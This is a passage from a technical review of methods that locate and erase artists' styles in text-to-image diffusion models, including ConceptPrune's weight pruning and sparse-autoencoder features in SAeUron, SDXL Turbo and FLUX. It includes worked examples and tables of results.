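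*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) removes styles such as Van Gogh's and "Artist Sketch" from models, using the UnlearnCanvas benchmark. It also analyzes shifts in neuron activations using Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Jaccard similarity can show whether two conditions activate the same neurons, but like a z-score, it doesn't show whether those neurons produce the style.

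*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) cites research that identified memorisation neurons in cross-attention layers, which are involved in reproducing pictures from the training data. Such neurons may also explain LocoGen's result for Dalí, since most of the Dalí prompts contain the title of a real painting. Switching off neurons that help the model reproduce *The Persistence of Memory* would lower the CLIP score for "style of Salvador Dali" even if the model could still generate other subjects in his style. Testing prompts for subjects that Dalí never painted would distinguish between the two explanations.

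## Finding style-specific weights in the feed-forward layers

Single neurons are more natural units in feed-forward layers than in cross-attention layers, so they are a better place to look for a style neuron. In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) searched the feed-forward layers for what they call skilled neurons. They weakened the styles of five artists by setting between 1% and 3% of the weights in certain matrices to zero, with little harm to images from ordinary prompts. However, they removed connections between neurons rather than whole neurons, and their search can't distinguish the weights for Van Gogh's style from those for painting in general.

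### How ConceptPrune chooses weights

Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

h = σ(W₁z)

output = W₂h

where z is the vector at one position in the picture, σ is the nonlinear function, and each entry of h is the activation of one hidden neuron. In the widest layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, there are 5,120 hidden neurons and the output has 1,280 coordinates, so W₂ has about 6.6 million weights. The weight W₂[i, j] determines how much hidden neuron j adds to coordinate i of the output. ConceptPrune changes only the W₂ matrices, of which the model has 16.

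The method borrows its score from Wanda, a technique for shrinking language models. A weight has little effect if it is small or if its input is usually close to zero, so Wanda multiplies the two quantities:

S[i, j] = |W₂[i, j]| · ‖h_j‖

Here ‖h_j‖ is the norm of neuron j's activations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares over all prompts and all positions in the picture. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores because a model can do without them. Chavhan and colleagues instead delete weights from the top of the ranking:

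1. Run the model on "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and on "a cat", with the same starting noise and 50 denoising steps. Repeat this for 19 other everyday words, such as "chair", "horse" and "building".
2. At each step, compute every weight's score twice, once from the prompts that name the artist and once from those that don't.
3. In each row of W₂, keep the k% of weights with the highest scores for the artist prompts. For all five artists, k is 2.
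4. Call a remaining weight skilled if its score is higher with the artist than without.
5. Collect the weights that are skilled in at least one of the first ten or so steps, and set them to zero permanently.

The search needs only 40 generated pictures and no training. The table works through one invented row with four weights.

| Weight | Magnitude | Input norm with artist | Score with artist | Input norm without artist | Score without artist |
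|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 12 | 2.4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |

With k at 50%, weights 1 and 2 have the highest scores for the artist prompts. Weight 1 drops out because its score is lower with the artist than without, so weight 2 is the only skilled weight. Weight 3 is the largest of the four, but its input is too weak for it to reach the top half.

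### What makes a weight "skilled"

Setting weight 2 to zero stops its hidden neuron from affecting one coordinate of the output. The neuron still responds to "Van Gogh", and it still affects other coordinates through any weights that weren't set to zero. Chavhan and colleagues therefore remove weight neurons, as Liu and colleagues did in *Cones*, rather than switching off hidden neurons.

The comparison in step 4 nevertheless depends only on the hidden neuron. A weight's magnitude is the same with and without the artist, so it cancels out. Writing h* for the activations with the artist, a nonzero weight passes exactly when

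‖h*_j‖ > ‖h_j‖

Either all of a neuron's connections pass this comparison or none do. In effect, the method finds the hidden neurons that are more active when the prompt names the artist, then cuts the connections from those neurons that rank highly in their rows. If a few neurons carried Van Gogh's style, most of the skilled weights would start from those few neurons. Chavhan and colleagues report what percentage of each layer's weights are skilled, but that percentage doesn't show whether the weights start from a few neurons or from thousands.

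The method also sets no minimum difference. If the norm for weight 1 rose from 5 to 5.1 instead of falling to 4, the weight would count as skilled and have the highest score in the row, although the artist's name had raised its neuron's norm by only 2%. Conversely, the norm for weight 4 could rise from 2 to 19 and the weight would still miss the top half, with a score of 1.9. The ranking in step 3 favours weights that are important to the picture as a whole, even if the neurons for other weights respond far more to the artist's name.

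The skilled weights made up less than 3% of the W₂ matrices, or about 0.12% of the whole model. Chavhan and colleagues take this as a sign that a very small part of the model generates each concept. But that part is still about a million connections in a U-Net with 860 million parameters, and the percentage mostly reflects the method's settings, which allow it to select at most 2% of the W₂ weights at any one step. If an artist's name raised and lowered neurons' norms at random, about half of that 2% would pass the comparison, and merging ten steps would bring the total somewhat above 1%. Two sets of prompts that differed in something other than style could therefore produce a mask of about the same size.

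The choice of reference prompt is a more serious problem. "A cat" doesn't mention painting, so a hidden neuron that responded to paint in general would be more active when the prompt names the artist, and all of its connections would pass.

Key and value neurons are partly arbitrary because their axes can be rotated, but this problem only partly affects ConceptPrune. The nonlinear function fixes the axes of the hidden neurons, so the comparison in step 4 is meaningful. No such function acts on the output coordinates, and adjusting the neighbouring weights could compensate for almost any rotation of them. The pictures would stay the same, but the individual entries of W₂ would change, and so would the set of connections that rank in the top 2%.

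*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about magnitudes. It treats each column of a weight matrix as a neuron and argues that the column's direction matters more to a concept than its length. In a toy experiment with the prompt word "cat", a small rotation of a whole layer clearly changed the animal, but changing only the columns' lengths did not. One experiment on one object is weak evidence about artists' styles, but it suggests that a weight's size may be a poor guide to what the weight contributes.

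### Results for five artists

Chavhan and colleagues tested Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso, Leonardo da Vinci and Dalí in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each artist, they had ChatGPT write 50 prompts, each containing a painting's title and the artist's name. They measured the CLIP similarity between each picture and its prompt, multiplied by 100. A lower score suggests more complete removal of the style. They also report a stricter score, which counts a picture against the method if it matches the prompt better than the original model's picture does. To check for damage, they generated pictures from 30,000 captions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

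In the published version of the paper, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025) added more methods for comparison, including Selective Amnesia, which retrains the whole U-Net, and MACE, which changes the cross-attention layers. The table gives averages over the five artists.

| Method | Similarity to artist prompts (lower is better) | COCO similarity (higher is better) | Stricter score (higher is better) | COCO Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
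|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1 | 31.3 | 23.0 | 14.5 |
| ESD | 34.1 | 30.7 | 49.2 | 15.9 |
| UCE | 32.8 | 31.3 | 44.0 | 15.7 |
| MACE | 28.2 | 31.0 | 85.4 | 15.1 |
| Selective Amnesia | 27.1 | 31.3 | 86.9 | 14.7 |
| ConceptPrune | 26.9 | 29.9 | 94.0 | 16.9 |

ConceptPrune has the best average removal scores, although Selective Amnesia comes very close on similarity and does less damage to other pictures. On the stricter score, the differences between the edited models are easier to interpret than the rise from 23.0 to 94.0, because it is unclear how the original model can score 23.0 when compared with its own pictures.

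ConceptPrune also had an unimpressive result for Van Gogh, which the averages obscure. After pruning, prompts for his style had a similarity of 29.2, and four of the eight rival methods brought it lower, including Selective Amnesia at 24.5. ConceptPrune did much better on Monet (23.6) and Picasso (25.3), scoring 100 on the stricter measure for both.

The fall in similarity doesn't seem to be just general damage to the model. Chavhan and colleagues removed weights from the top of Wanda's ranking, whose removal should do the most damage, yet similarity fell by only 1.4 points on COCO captions, compared with 15.2 on the artist prompts. But COCO captions describe photographs, so a model that could no longer produce any kind of painting could still do well on them.

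The search used words such as "cat" and "chair", so its success on titles of paintings suggests that the selected weights matter for more than those 20 words. But the titles also make the result harder to interpret. Similarity is measured against the whole prompt, including the title, so, as with LocoGen's Dalí prompts, it could fall because the model had lost a memorised painting rather than the artist's style.

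Chavhan and colleagues also applied the method to Stable Diffusion 2.0, where it lowered the similarity more than UCE did for all five artists, and to SDXL, where it did so for every artist except Dalí. These comparisons don't include the unedited models, so they show which method removed more of the style but not how much either removed.

### The same pruning in other layers

Chavhan and colleagues tested whether W₂ was the right place to prune by using the same procedure to prune 2% of the weights in other parts of the model. The table gives the similarity to the artist prompts after pruning in each part, with the average of the five artists in the last row.

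| Artist | W₂ | W₁ | Cross-attention values | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 29.2 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 33.2 |
| Monet | 23.6 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Leonardo | 26.5 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 29.4 |
| Picasso | 25.3 | 26.5 | 27.7 | 28.7 |
| Dalí | 29.8 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| Average | 26.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 31.1 |

Pruning W₂ worked best for every artist except Dalí, for whom pruning the cross-attention value matrices worked better. W₂'s advantage over W₁ is fairly convincing because W₁ has twice as many weights, so pruning 2% removes more connections from W₁ than from W₂. The advantage over the value matrices is less convincing because W₂ has almost seven times as many weights as a value matrix in the widest layers, so pruning 2% of each removes more weights from W₂. Pruning the key matrices distorted objects and textures so badly that the researchers did not report scores for them.

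More surprisingly, all the pruned models scored low. Pruning the text encoder, the least effective choice, still gave an average of 31.1, 11 points below the original model's 42.1. Pruning this different part of the model therefore produced nearly three-quarters of ConceptPrune's 15.2-point drop. Pruning the text encoder may remove much of the style, or the prompts with famous titles may lose similarity after almost any disturbance. In either case, only about four points of ConceptPrune's drop favour W₂ over the text encoder.

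Chavhan and colleagues support their choice of layer by comparing activations. For each type of layer, they plotted the norms of the 1% of input neurons with the largest activations, using prompts with and without the target concept. The average norms differed clearly for the neurons that feed W₂, but not for those in the other layers examined. This is evidence that the hidden neurons respond to the change of prompt, but not that they respond selectively to the concept.

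### Removing the "unskilled" weights

Chavhan and colleagues also ran a reverse test. They set to zero weights that ranked in the top 2% for the artist prompts but scored lower with the artist in the prompt than without, as weight 1 does in the example. In the example pictures, the object disappeared and Van Gogh's style remained.

This comparison is the most persuasive part of the study. Both sets of weights come from the top of the ranking, so the loss of important connections can't by itself explain why one cut removes the style and the other removes the object. The comparison is also a fairer control than removing random weights, because most random weights have low scores and removing them has little effect. LocoGen's neuron experiment had no such comparison.

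Still, the evidence consists of selected pictures rather than measurements, and the two sets need not be the same size. The reverse test may also have separated photographs from paintings, rather than cats from Van Gogh's style. The unskilled weights come from neurons that are more active for "a cat" than for "a cat in the style of Van Gogh", and some of these neurons may produce photographic detail. A painting doesn't need that detail, so removing it could harm the cat without changing the brushstrokes.

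A researcher can tell these explanations apart by pruning the weights linked to Van Gogh's style and then prompting the model for other painters' styles. Chavhan and colleagues report that those other styles remain largely intact and that few adversarial prompts bring Van Gogh's style back.

### What the first ten steps say about timing

Chavhan and colleagues chose ten steps after trying 1 to 15 and comparing the pictures, including some for "A painting in the style of Van Gogh". With too few steps, the mask missed some of the relevant weights and the concept still appeared in the pictures. With more than ten, the pictures became noticeably worse. They infer that the model forms a style early and adds fine detail later, whereas Tinaz and colleagues found that interventions on style work in the middle of generation.

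The two findings are compatible because ConceptPrune uses only the first ten steps to select weights but removes them for all 50. A weight selected at step 5 may have mattered to the style at step 25, and we can't tell from the experiment when its removal had an effect. A researcher could test this by using the original weights for the first ten steps and the pruned ones for the rest, then doing the reverse.

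### Later methods

One way to improve on ConceptPrune is to change what it does to the selected units. In the example, the neuron behind weight 2 had a norm of 12 with the artist and 3 without. Setting the weight to zero removes the whole contribution, including the part needed to draw an ordinary cat. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison of scores to find where the concept appears in the feed-forward activations, but replaces those activations with averages recorded from a prompt without the concept. In the example, this would bring the neuron back to around 3.

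ActErase's replacement method worked better than ConceptPrune's pruning in Sun and colleagues' test on nudity. They detected 665 body parts in images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, 33 with ConceptPrune and 6 with ActErase. ActErase also had a slightly better (lower) Fréchet distance on COCO captions, at 16.65 compared with 17.50. For artists, Sun and colleagues used ConceptPrune's prompts for Van Gogh, Leonardo and Picasso, but measured style with a classifier instead of CLIP similarity. The methods scored nearly the same on the classifier's top prediction, so they also counted how often the artist was in its top three or five. Several methods can apparently stop a picture from looking most like a Van Gogh, but it is harder to determine how much of his style is left.

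*Forget-It-All* is closer to ConceptPrune. According to *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it also scores the individual weights of W₂ with and without the concept and prunes the ones it selects. The same paper describes *NeurErase*, which instead switches off the cross-attention value neurons, and only during the early denoising steps. This limits the damage to later steps, but the argument about rotation still applies fully to these neurons.

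Li and colleagues use the word "neuron" for a whole linear module, which they call a "Unit Neuron". One W₂ matrix with 6.6 million weights would count as a single neuron. Their method, CeFlune, records how each module responds over the course of generation, with a prompt for the concept and with an empty prompt, and then fine-tunes the modules that respond most to the concept. Because Unit Neurons are so large, results about them don't show whether a style depends on a few coordinates or connections.

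*Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) questions whether neurons are specific enough for this purpose, since a neuron associated with a concept may also control something general, such as colour or material. Its method trains a mask over the model's weights, using the objectives of existing methods such as ESD, rather than pruning such neurons directly. This has the advantage of selecting weights for their effect on the model's predictions instead of for their activations. For styles, though, the objection is only partly technical, because colour is part of what makes a picture look like a Van Gogh.

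*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) makes a similar objection to ConceptPrune specifically. If a neuron contributes to several concepts, suppressing it to remove one will harm the others. One of ConceptPrune's results on objects is consistent with this, since pruning for the English springer, a dog breed, also removed some related breeds. Impressionists who share a palette and loose brushwork could be just as hard to separate.

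Despite these doubts, *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) treats it as established that information about a concept is concentrated in a small subset of the cross-attention weights. It cites LocoGen and *Cones* for this, but neither experiment is strong enough to establish it. The paper's method uses gradients to find each concept's weights, then measures how concepts are related by the overlap between their weights. It therefore relies on different concepts sharing weights, which makes it difficult to remove a concept cleanly.

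In *A Single Neuron Works*, He, Weng and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim about small numbers of units. They worked on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". They keep only units that are active for the first kind of prompt and completely inactive for the second. This is much stricter than ConceptPrune's rule, under which any increase is enough. They then rank the remaining units by how often and how strongly they are active.

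Suppressing the top unit reduced detections of nudity from 646 to 25 on a benchmark of inappropriate prompts, and suppressing the top 20 reduced them only a little further, to 17. The Fréchet distance was 15.85, better than the rival methods achieved. Violence, a broader concept, was harder to remove. The share of prompts that produced violent pictures fell from 40.1% to 17.7%, slightly worse than the 14.2% achieved by RECE, an existing method.

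He and colleagues tested nudity, violence, guns and knives but no artists. A style might behave more like violence than like nudity, since it affects the whole picture and can take many forms. Their "single neuron" is one of 3,072 features that a sparse autoencoder learned from the text encoder's activations, not a neuron of Stable Diffusion. Suppressing it changes many of the encoder's 768 coordinates at once.

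## Learning style features with sparse autoencoders

He and colleagues applied their sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the text encoder. Other researchers have trained SAEs on the part of the model that makes the picture. A style with no neuron of its own may still have a direction in that part's activations, and an SAE can find it without knowing which styles to look for. In the most detailed study of styles, reversing one learned feature at each denoising step, rather than switching it off, was usually enough to remove a style and leave the others intact. The styles in that study were easy to tell apart, though.

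### Why a style can have a direction but no neuron

A layer with 1,280 neurons can have at most 1,280 directions at right angles to one another, but a text-to-image model can produce many more objects, textures and artists' styles than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents the extra concepts by letting their directions overlap.

For example, suppose a layer with two neurons represents three styles. Their directions are (0.71, 0.71) for Van Gogh, (−0.97, 0.26) for Monet and (0.26, −0.97) for Dürer, each 120° from the others. As before, a style's strength is the dot product of the activation vector and the style's direction.

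| Prompt names | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Van Gogh strength | Monet strength | Dürer strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Monet | −4.8 | 1.3 | −2.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Dürer | 1.3 | −4.8 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 5 |
| Van Gogh and Monet | −1.3 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −5 |

Neuron 1 is positive for both Van Gogh and Dürer, and neuron 2 for both Van Gogh and Monet, so neither neuron is specific to one artist. The directions do separate the artists, because a prompt that names one artist gives a positive strength only for that artist. But if a prompt names two artists, both strengths fall by half. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once. It also works better in larger layers, since two random directions among 1,280 neurons typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 here.

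Looking for directions also avoids the problem that rotating an attention head changes its neurons but not the generated image. If all the activation vectors rotate, the dictionary's directions can rotate with them and fit exactly as well.

### Training the autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder compresses a vector into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. An SAE can use more numbers than the original vector has, but only a few of them may differ from zero at a time, as the primer in *Position* (2025) explains. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, use an SAE of this form:

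z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + αL_aux

Here x is an activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction and b is a learned offset. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. (Some SAEs instead add a penalty on the size of z to the loss.)

The two-neuron example shows what a successful SAE would do. Suppose the columns of W_dec are the three styles' directions, the encoder computes the three strengths, b is zero, and k is 1. For the Van Gogh prompt, the strengths are 5, −2.5 and −2.5. TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.71, 0.71), which is the original vector (3.5, 3.5).

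When features stop being active, the term L_aux trains them to reconstruct the vector too, which gives them a chance to become useful again. The loss has no term for style, so an SAE learns a direction for Van Gogh's style only if that direction reduces the reconstruction error over the training data.

In a picture model, the researcher also has to choose which activations to use. Cywiński and Deja treat each position in the grid, at each denoising step, as a separate training example. Their layers have 16 × 16 positions, so one picture generated in 50 steps gives 12,800 vectors of 1,280 numbers. The SAE's input doesn't include a vector's position or step. *Revelio* (2024) instead averages the activations over all positions before training. That might suit a style that covers the whole picture, but it discards information about where the style appears.

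The SAE in *SAeUron* has 20,480 features, 16 for every neuron, and k is 32. During training it uses a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch instead of exactly 32 at each position. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses this variant. BatchTopK lets the SAE use more features for detailed areas and fewer for plain backgrounds. At a single step, pictures averaged 8,192 active features over their 256 positions, ranging from 5,103 to 11,276.

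### Choosing a feature for each style

Cywiński and Deja used the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned for the UnlearnCanvas benchmark. To decide where to train the SAE, they removed one cross-attention block at a time by passing its input straight through. Removing block up.1.2 made the style almost disappear from their example pictures.

This roughly agrees with LocoGen, which found that layers 8 and 9 control style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. If LocoGen numbers the layers in the order they run, up.1.2 is layer 9 counting from 0, or layer 10 counting from 1.

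The training prompts covered the benchmark's 20 kinds of object, with 80 prompts for each, and added "in {style} style" for each of 50 styles. For the next stage, the researchers used 20 other prompts, such as "A man hiking through a dense forest", and again combined every prompt with every style. They then scored each feature i for style c at each step t:

score = μ(i, t, D_c) / Σ_j μ(j, t, D_c) − μ(i, t, D_¬c) / Σ_j μ(j, t, D_¬c)

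where μ is the average activation, D_c contains the activations for prompts with the style and D_¬c those for prompts without it. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity. The table gives three invented features, with a total average activity of 40 for Van Gogh and 32 for the other styles.

| Feature | Average for Van Gogh | Average for other styles | Share for Van Gogh | Share for other styles | Score |
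|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.2 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| C | 2 | 0.8 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.025 |

Feature A is the most active of the three for Van Gogh, but it scores zero because it accounts for the same share of activity in other styles. A hidden neuron that behaved like A would pass ConceptPrune's rule, which requires only an increase of any size. Feature B scores twice as high as C, although the two are equally active for Van Gogh.

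The score thus measures how selective a feature is for one style, with the subjects kept the same across styles. Its weakness is that it averages over many different styles. If feature B were just as active for one of the other 49 styles as for Van Gogh, its score would only fall from 0.05 to about 0.049. A feature shared by two similar styles can therefore still be selected by the ranking.

Almost all scores across the dictionary were close to zero, and very few features stood out for any one concept. The researchers also excluded features that were never active and those active more often than 99% of the others.

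### Reversing a feature instead of switching it off

To remove a style, Cywiński and Deja pass the block's output through the SAE during generation, change the chosen feature, and send the rebuilt vector on to the next block. Wherever the feature's activation f is above its average for the whole set of prompts, they replace it with

γ · μ · f

where μ is its average activation for the style being removed and γ is a negative number. They used γ = −1 for every style. In the table, feature B has μ = 2. At a position where its activation is 3, the method changes it to −6. Switching the feature off would change it to 0. The method therefore moves the vector three times as far as an ablation would, and leaves it pointing away from the style.

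This difference matters a lot for objects. In a test on cats, dogs and towers, the researchers tried between 1 and 30 features for each object, with γ between 0 and −30. With γ at 0, which switches the features off, the classifier stopped recognising the object in at most 8.7% of pictures. The best negative setting raised this to 97.0%. The researchers don't report this comparison for styles, so it is unclear how much of a style would remain if its feature were only switched off.

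Three things could keep an object in the picture after its features are turned off. Later blocks still receive the prompt, so they can add the object again. Other features may carry part of it. The SAE also leaves about 20% of the variation in the style block's activations unexplained. The method adds this part back unchanged to avoid damaging the picture, and it may include some of the style. A strong push in the opposite direction can overcome all three, so if reversing one feature removes a style, that doesn't mean the feature held the whole style.

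### Results for 50 styles

On UnlearnCanvas, *SAeUron* removed styles about as well as the best fine-tuning methods and did less damage to everything else. The table gives averages over the 50 styles. SalUn and EDiff remove a concept by fine-tuning the model.

| Method | Removed style no longer recognised | Other styles still recognised | Objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.58% | 80.97% | 93.96% |
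| EDiff | 92.42% | 73.91% | 98.93% |
| SalUn | 86.26% | 90.39% | 95.08% |
| SAeUron | 95.80% | 99.10% | 99.40% |

The third column is the most informative for finding style units, because LocoGen's neuron experiment didn't test other styles. Reversing one style's feature barely affected the other 49 styles, which is good evidence that the features are selective within this set.

The researchers then removed 49 of the 50 styles at once and checked whether the model could still produce the last one. They did this three times, keeping a different randomly chosen style each time. The classifier failed to recognise the removed styles in 99.29% of pictures and recognised the remaining style in 96.67%. If most of the styles had depended on the same few features, removing the other 49 should have removed the last one too.

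Each style needed only one feature at each denoising step, whereas most objects needed several. For the object tests, the researchers chose one feature for cats, 20 for flowers and 30 for trees, with γ between −5 and −30. The method ranks features separately at every step, so a style's feature at step 10 can differ from its feature at step 60. Over the 100 steps used in the benchmark, it could use up to 100 features for a single style.

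Cywiński and Deja also gave the model an empty prompt and added the directions of the top-scoring features for a style at every step. The example pictures show signs of Picasso, Pastel and three other styles. These are selected examples without measurements, but the result is important because the pictures gained a style even though the prompt was empty.

The heatmaps of the style features are harder to interpret. The features were active on patches with patterns typical of the style, such as the brick pattern in the Bricks style, but mostly in the background rather than on the object. The classifier's results show that changing such features removes the style from the whole picture. But a painter's brushwork should appear on the object as well as in the background, so a feature that covers only the background may be only part of the style.

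The benchmark makes the task easier in two ways. Most importantly, the SAE was trained on only 50 styles and 20 kinds of object, with 20,480 features for these 1,000 combinations. Each style also covered the whole picture in about one of every 50 training examples, so a direction for it would reduce the reconstruction error at many positions. The original Stable Diffusion can imitate far more artists, each of whom would appear much less often in a general training set.

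To measure how much the training data matters, Cywiński and Deja trained another SAE on a random half of the styles and tested it on both halves.

| Styles | Removed style no longer recognised | Other styles still recognised | Objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the SAE's training data | 99.76% | 99.23% | 98.48% |
| Not in its training data | 51.00% | 67.38% | 98.36% |

Removal failed about half the time for the unseen styles and often damaged other styles. The SAE had learned some directions that were useful for new styles, but they were much less selective. An SAE trained on everyday pictures may therefore lack a feature specific to a little-known painter, even if the model can imitate that painter well.

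The second advantage is that the benchmark's styles, which come from a photo editor's filters, are mostly easy to tell apart. In the object tests, removing one object could also suppress similar ones. After the researchers removed cats, using one feature per step with γ at −15, the classifier recognised 0.6% of the cats but also 0% of the dogs and only 3.0% of the rabbits. During the first ten steps, the top features for removing cats and for removing dogs both included feature 17,704, which was active on the heads of both animals.

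Painters with similar styles, such as Monet and Sisley, could share a top-ranked feature in the same way.

### Dictionaries for SDXL Turbo and FLUX

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate a picture in a single step. They used 1.5 million captions of ordinary web pictures, not chosen to cover particular styles. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1.

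| Study | Activations | Steps used for training | Features | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and Deja | Output of one cross-attention block | All 50 | 20,480 | 32 |
| Surkov and colleagues | What each of four blocks adds to the picture vectors | One | 5,120 per block | 160 |
| Shabalin and colleagues | Picture vectors at double-stream layer 18 | One | 64,000 | 64 |

The figures for SDXL Turbo and FLUX are for the SAEs that each team used in its main comparisons. Both teams also tried other sizes.

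Surkov and colleagues turned features on and off by hand in SDXL Turbo and found that its four blocks had different roles. One early block mainly affected composition, up.0.0 added details, and up.0.1 affected colour, texture and style. To test this more systematically, they generated pairs of pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They ranked the features by how much more active each was in one picture than in the other, then transferred the top features while the model generated the second picture.

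There were nine kinds of change, with 47 pairs for style. The researchers used CLIP to measure how closely the result matched the new prompt and LPIPS to measure how much the picture had changed overall. For the same amount of change, SAE features moved the picture closer to the new prompt than neurons did in every category except deleting an object, even though each block had 51,200 neurons and only 5,120 features. Copying all of a block's activations was also highly effective, so the benefit of SAE features lies largely in being able to choose a few of them.

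For changes of style, colour, material and background, most of the selected features came from up.0.1. The ranking uses activations, so this is evidence of what the features respond to, not of their effect on the picture. It still fits well with the results of prompt swapping, which measures something different and was done in SDXL rather than its faster version. SDXL has 24 cross-attention layers on the way down, ten in the middle and ten in up.0.0, so up.0.1 begins at layer 45 if the layers are numbered in the order they run. The best window for style that Basu and colleagues found in SDXL also begins at layer 45.

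Surkov and colleagues treat style as one category, so their results don't show whether any feature is specific to one artist. A block could specialise in texture and colour and still represent Van Gogh's style by combining dozens of general features, such as thick strokes and strong yellows.

The clearest style feature in FLUX is for anime, a Japanese style of animation. When Shabalin and colleagues added its direction to the picture vectors, it had an effect for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person", so it fails the requirement of generality. They suggest that a feature in a later layer may do little unless earlier layers have prepared a related picture. If so, an addition test with Van Gogh's feature might work on a painting of a house but fail on a photograph of one.

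Shabalin and colleagues also tried a second kind of dictionary, called ITDA, which uses activation vectors from the training data as its directions instead of learning them. The two dictionaries scored about the same on how easily a language model could interpret their features. On inspection, however, the ITDA features mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the SAE features mostly stood for concrete things such as hats and faces. A search for styles may therefore give different results with a different kind of dictionary, even when the two dictionaries get similar scores on the usual measures.

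Their study also found that, although feed-forward neurons were generally harder to interpret than SAE features, several had exceptionally high scores. These neurons were active over continuous areas of the picture with a fixed meaning, and the researchers think they probably affect the result. None of the reported examples is an artist's style, which may not be surprising, since Su and colleagues found that artists' names often have little effect in FLUX.

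### Catching the artist's name in the text encoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the text encoder could detect an artist's name before generation starts. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained one on the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, using each token's vector as a separate training example. It then changed individual features to move the encoded prompt towards a chosen attribute before the prompt reached the U-Net. Searching for style features is much simpler in the text encoder, because a researcher could compare thousands of artists' names without generating a picture.

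A style feature found in the text encoder may respond only to the artist's name, so a prompt that describes the brushwork could still produce the style after the feature is suppressed. Shabalin and colleagues also argue that sparse autoencoders on the text encoder are less likely to reveal the concepts used by the part of the model that generates the image.

Removing the feature at one token may not be enough either. Later token positions in CLIP's encoder also carry information about the name, so an intervention in one of the last layers would have to change those positions.

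### One feature at different denoising steps

A feature found at one step may mean something different at another. Early in generation, the latent is almost pure noise, and a feature can only relate to rough shapes or to the prompt. Later, the same direction could correspond to visible brushstrokes. Cywiński and Deja found that their features tended to be active mainly in either the early steps or the middle and late ones. Their feature 17,704 ranked highly for both cats and dogs only during the first ten steps.

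Style features seem to become informative fairly late in generation. The researchers built a simple classifier that labelled pictures by comparing their feature activations with those of known examples. They used activations from the run with the empty prompt, so the style's name wasn't directly available to the classifier. The classifier did about as well with only the top-scoring feature for each style as with all the features. Its accuracy for styles began to rise around the 30th timestep, later than the accuracy for objects. This is consistent with Tinaz and colleagues' finding that style can still change in the middle of generation, after the composition is fixed.

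Each of the three ways to handle the steps has a drawback. A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder on all the steps together, as Cywiński and Deja did, and then score the features separately at each step. This allows for a feature's meaning to change between steps, but a style no longer has one fixed feature.

According to Cywiński and Deja, *Revelio* trains a separate SAE for each step. Each dictionary can then fit its own step, but researchers have no direct way to tell which feature at step 20 corresponds to a given feature at step 10.

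Training on one step takes the least compute, but it relies on the features carrying over to other steps. Surkov and colleagues found that their SAEs, trained on pictures generated in one step, also reconstructed activations well in the four-step version and in the original SDXL with 20 steps. After the first few steps, the same features mostly stayed active from one step to the next.

That last comparison was only between neighbouring steps, so gradual changes could still add up. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18°. Five changes of that size in the same direction would add up to 90°, and the first and last sets of active features would then have nothing in common. Comparing the first step directly with the last would show how much the active features change overall, but not whether the same feature has the same effect on the picture at both steps.

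Typical activations differ between denoising steps, whatever the prompt, so an SAE trained on all the steps may use some of its features to identify the step. Subtracting each step's average activation before training would remove the simplest of these differences, but it wouldn't help if the direction for a style changed between steps.

### Objections to learned dictionaries

The size of a dictionary affects what counts as one feature. Surkov and colleagues found that reconstruction improved as they increased either the number of features or k, so they had no natural size to choose. A small dictionary might have one feature for all impressionists, while a very large one might split Van Gogh's style into separate features for his skies and his portraits. The finding that a style needs one feature per step therefore applies to an SAE with 20,480 features, and a style might need several per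 step in a larger SAE.

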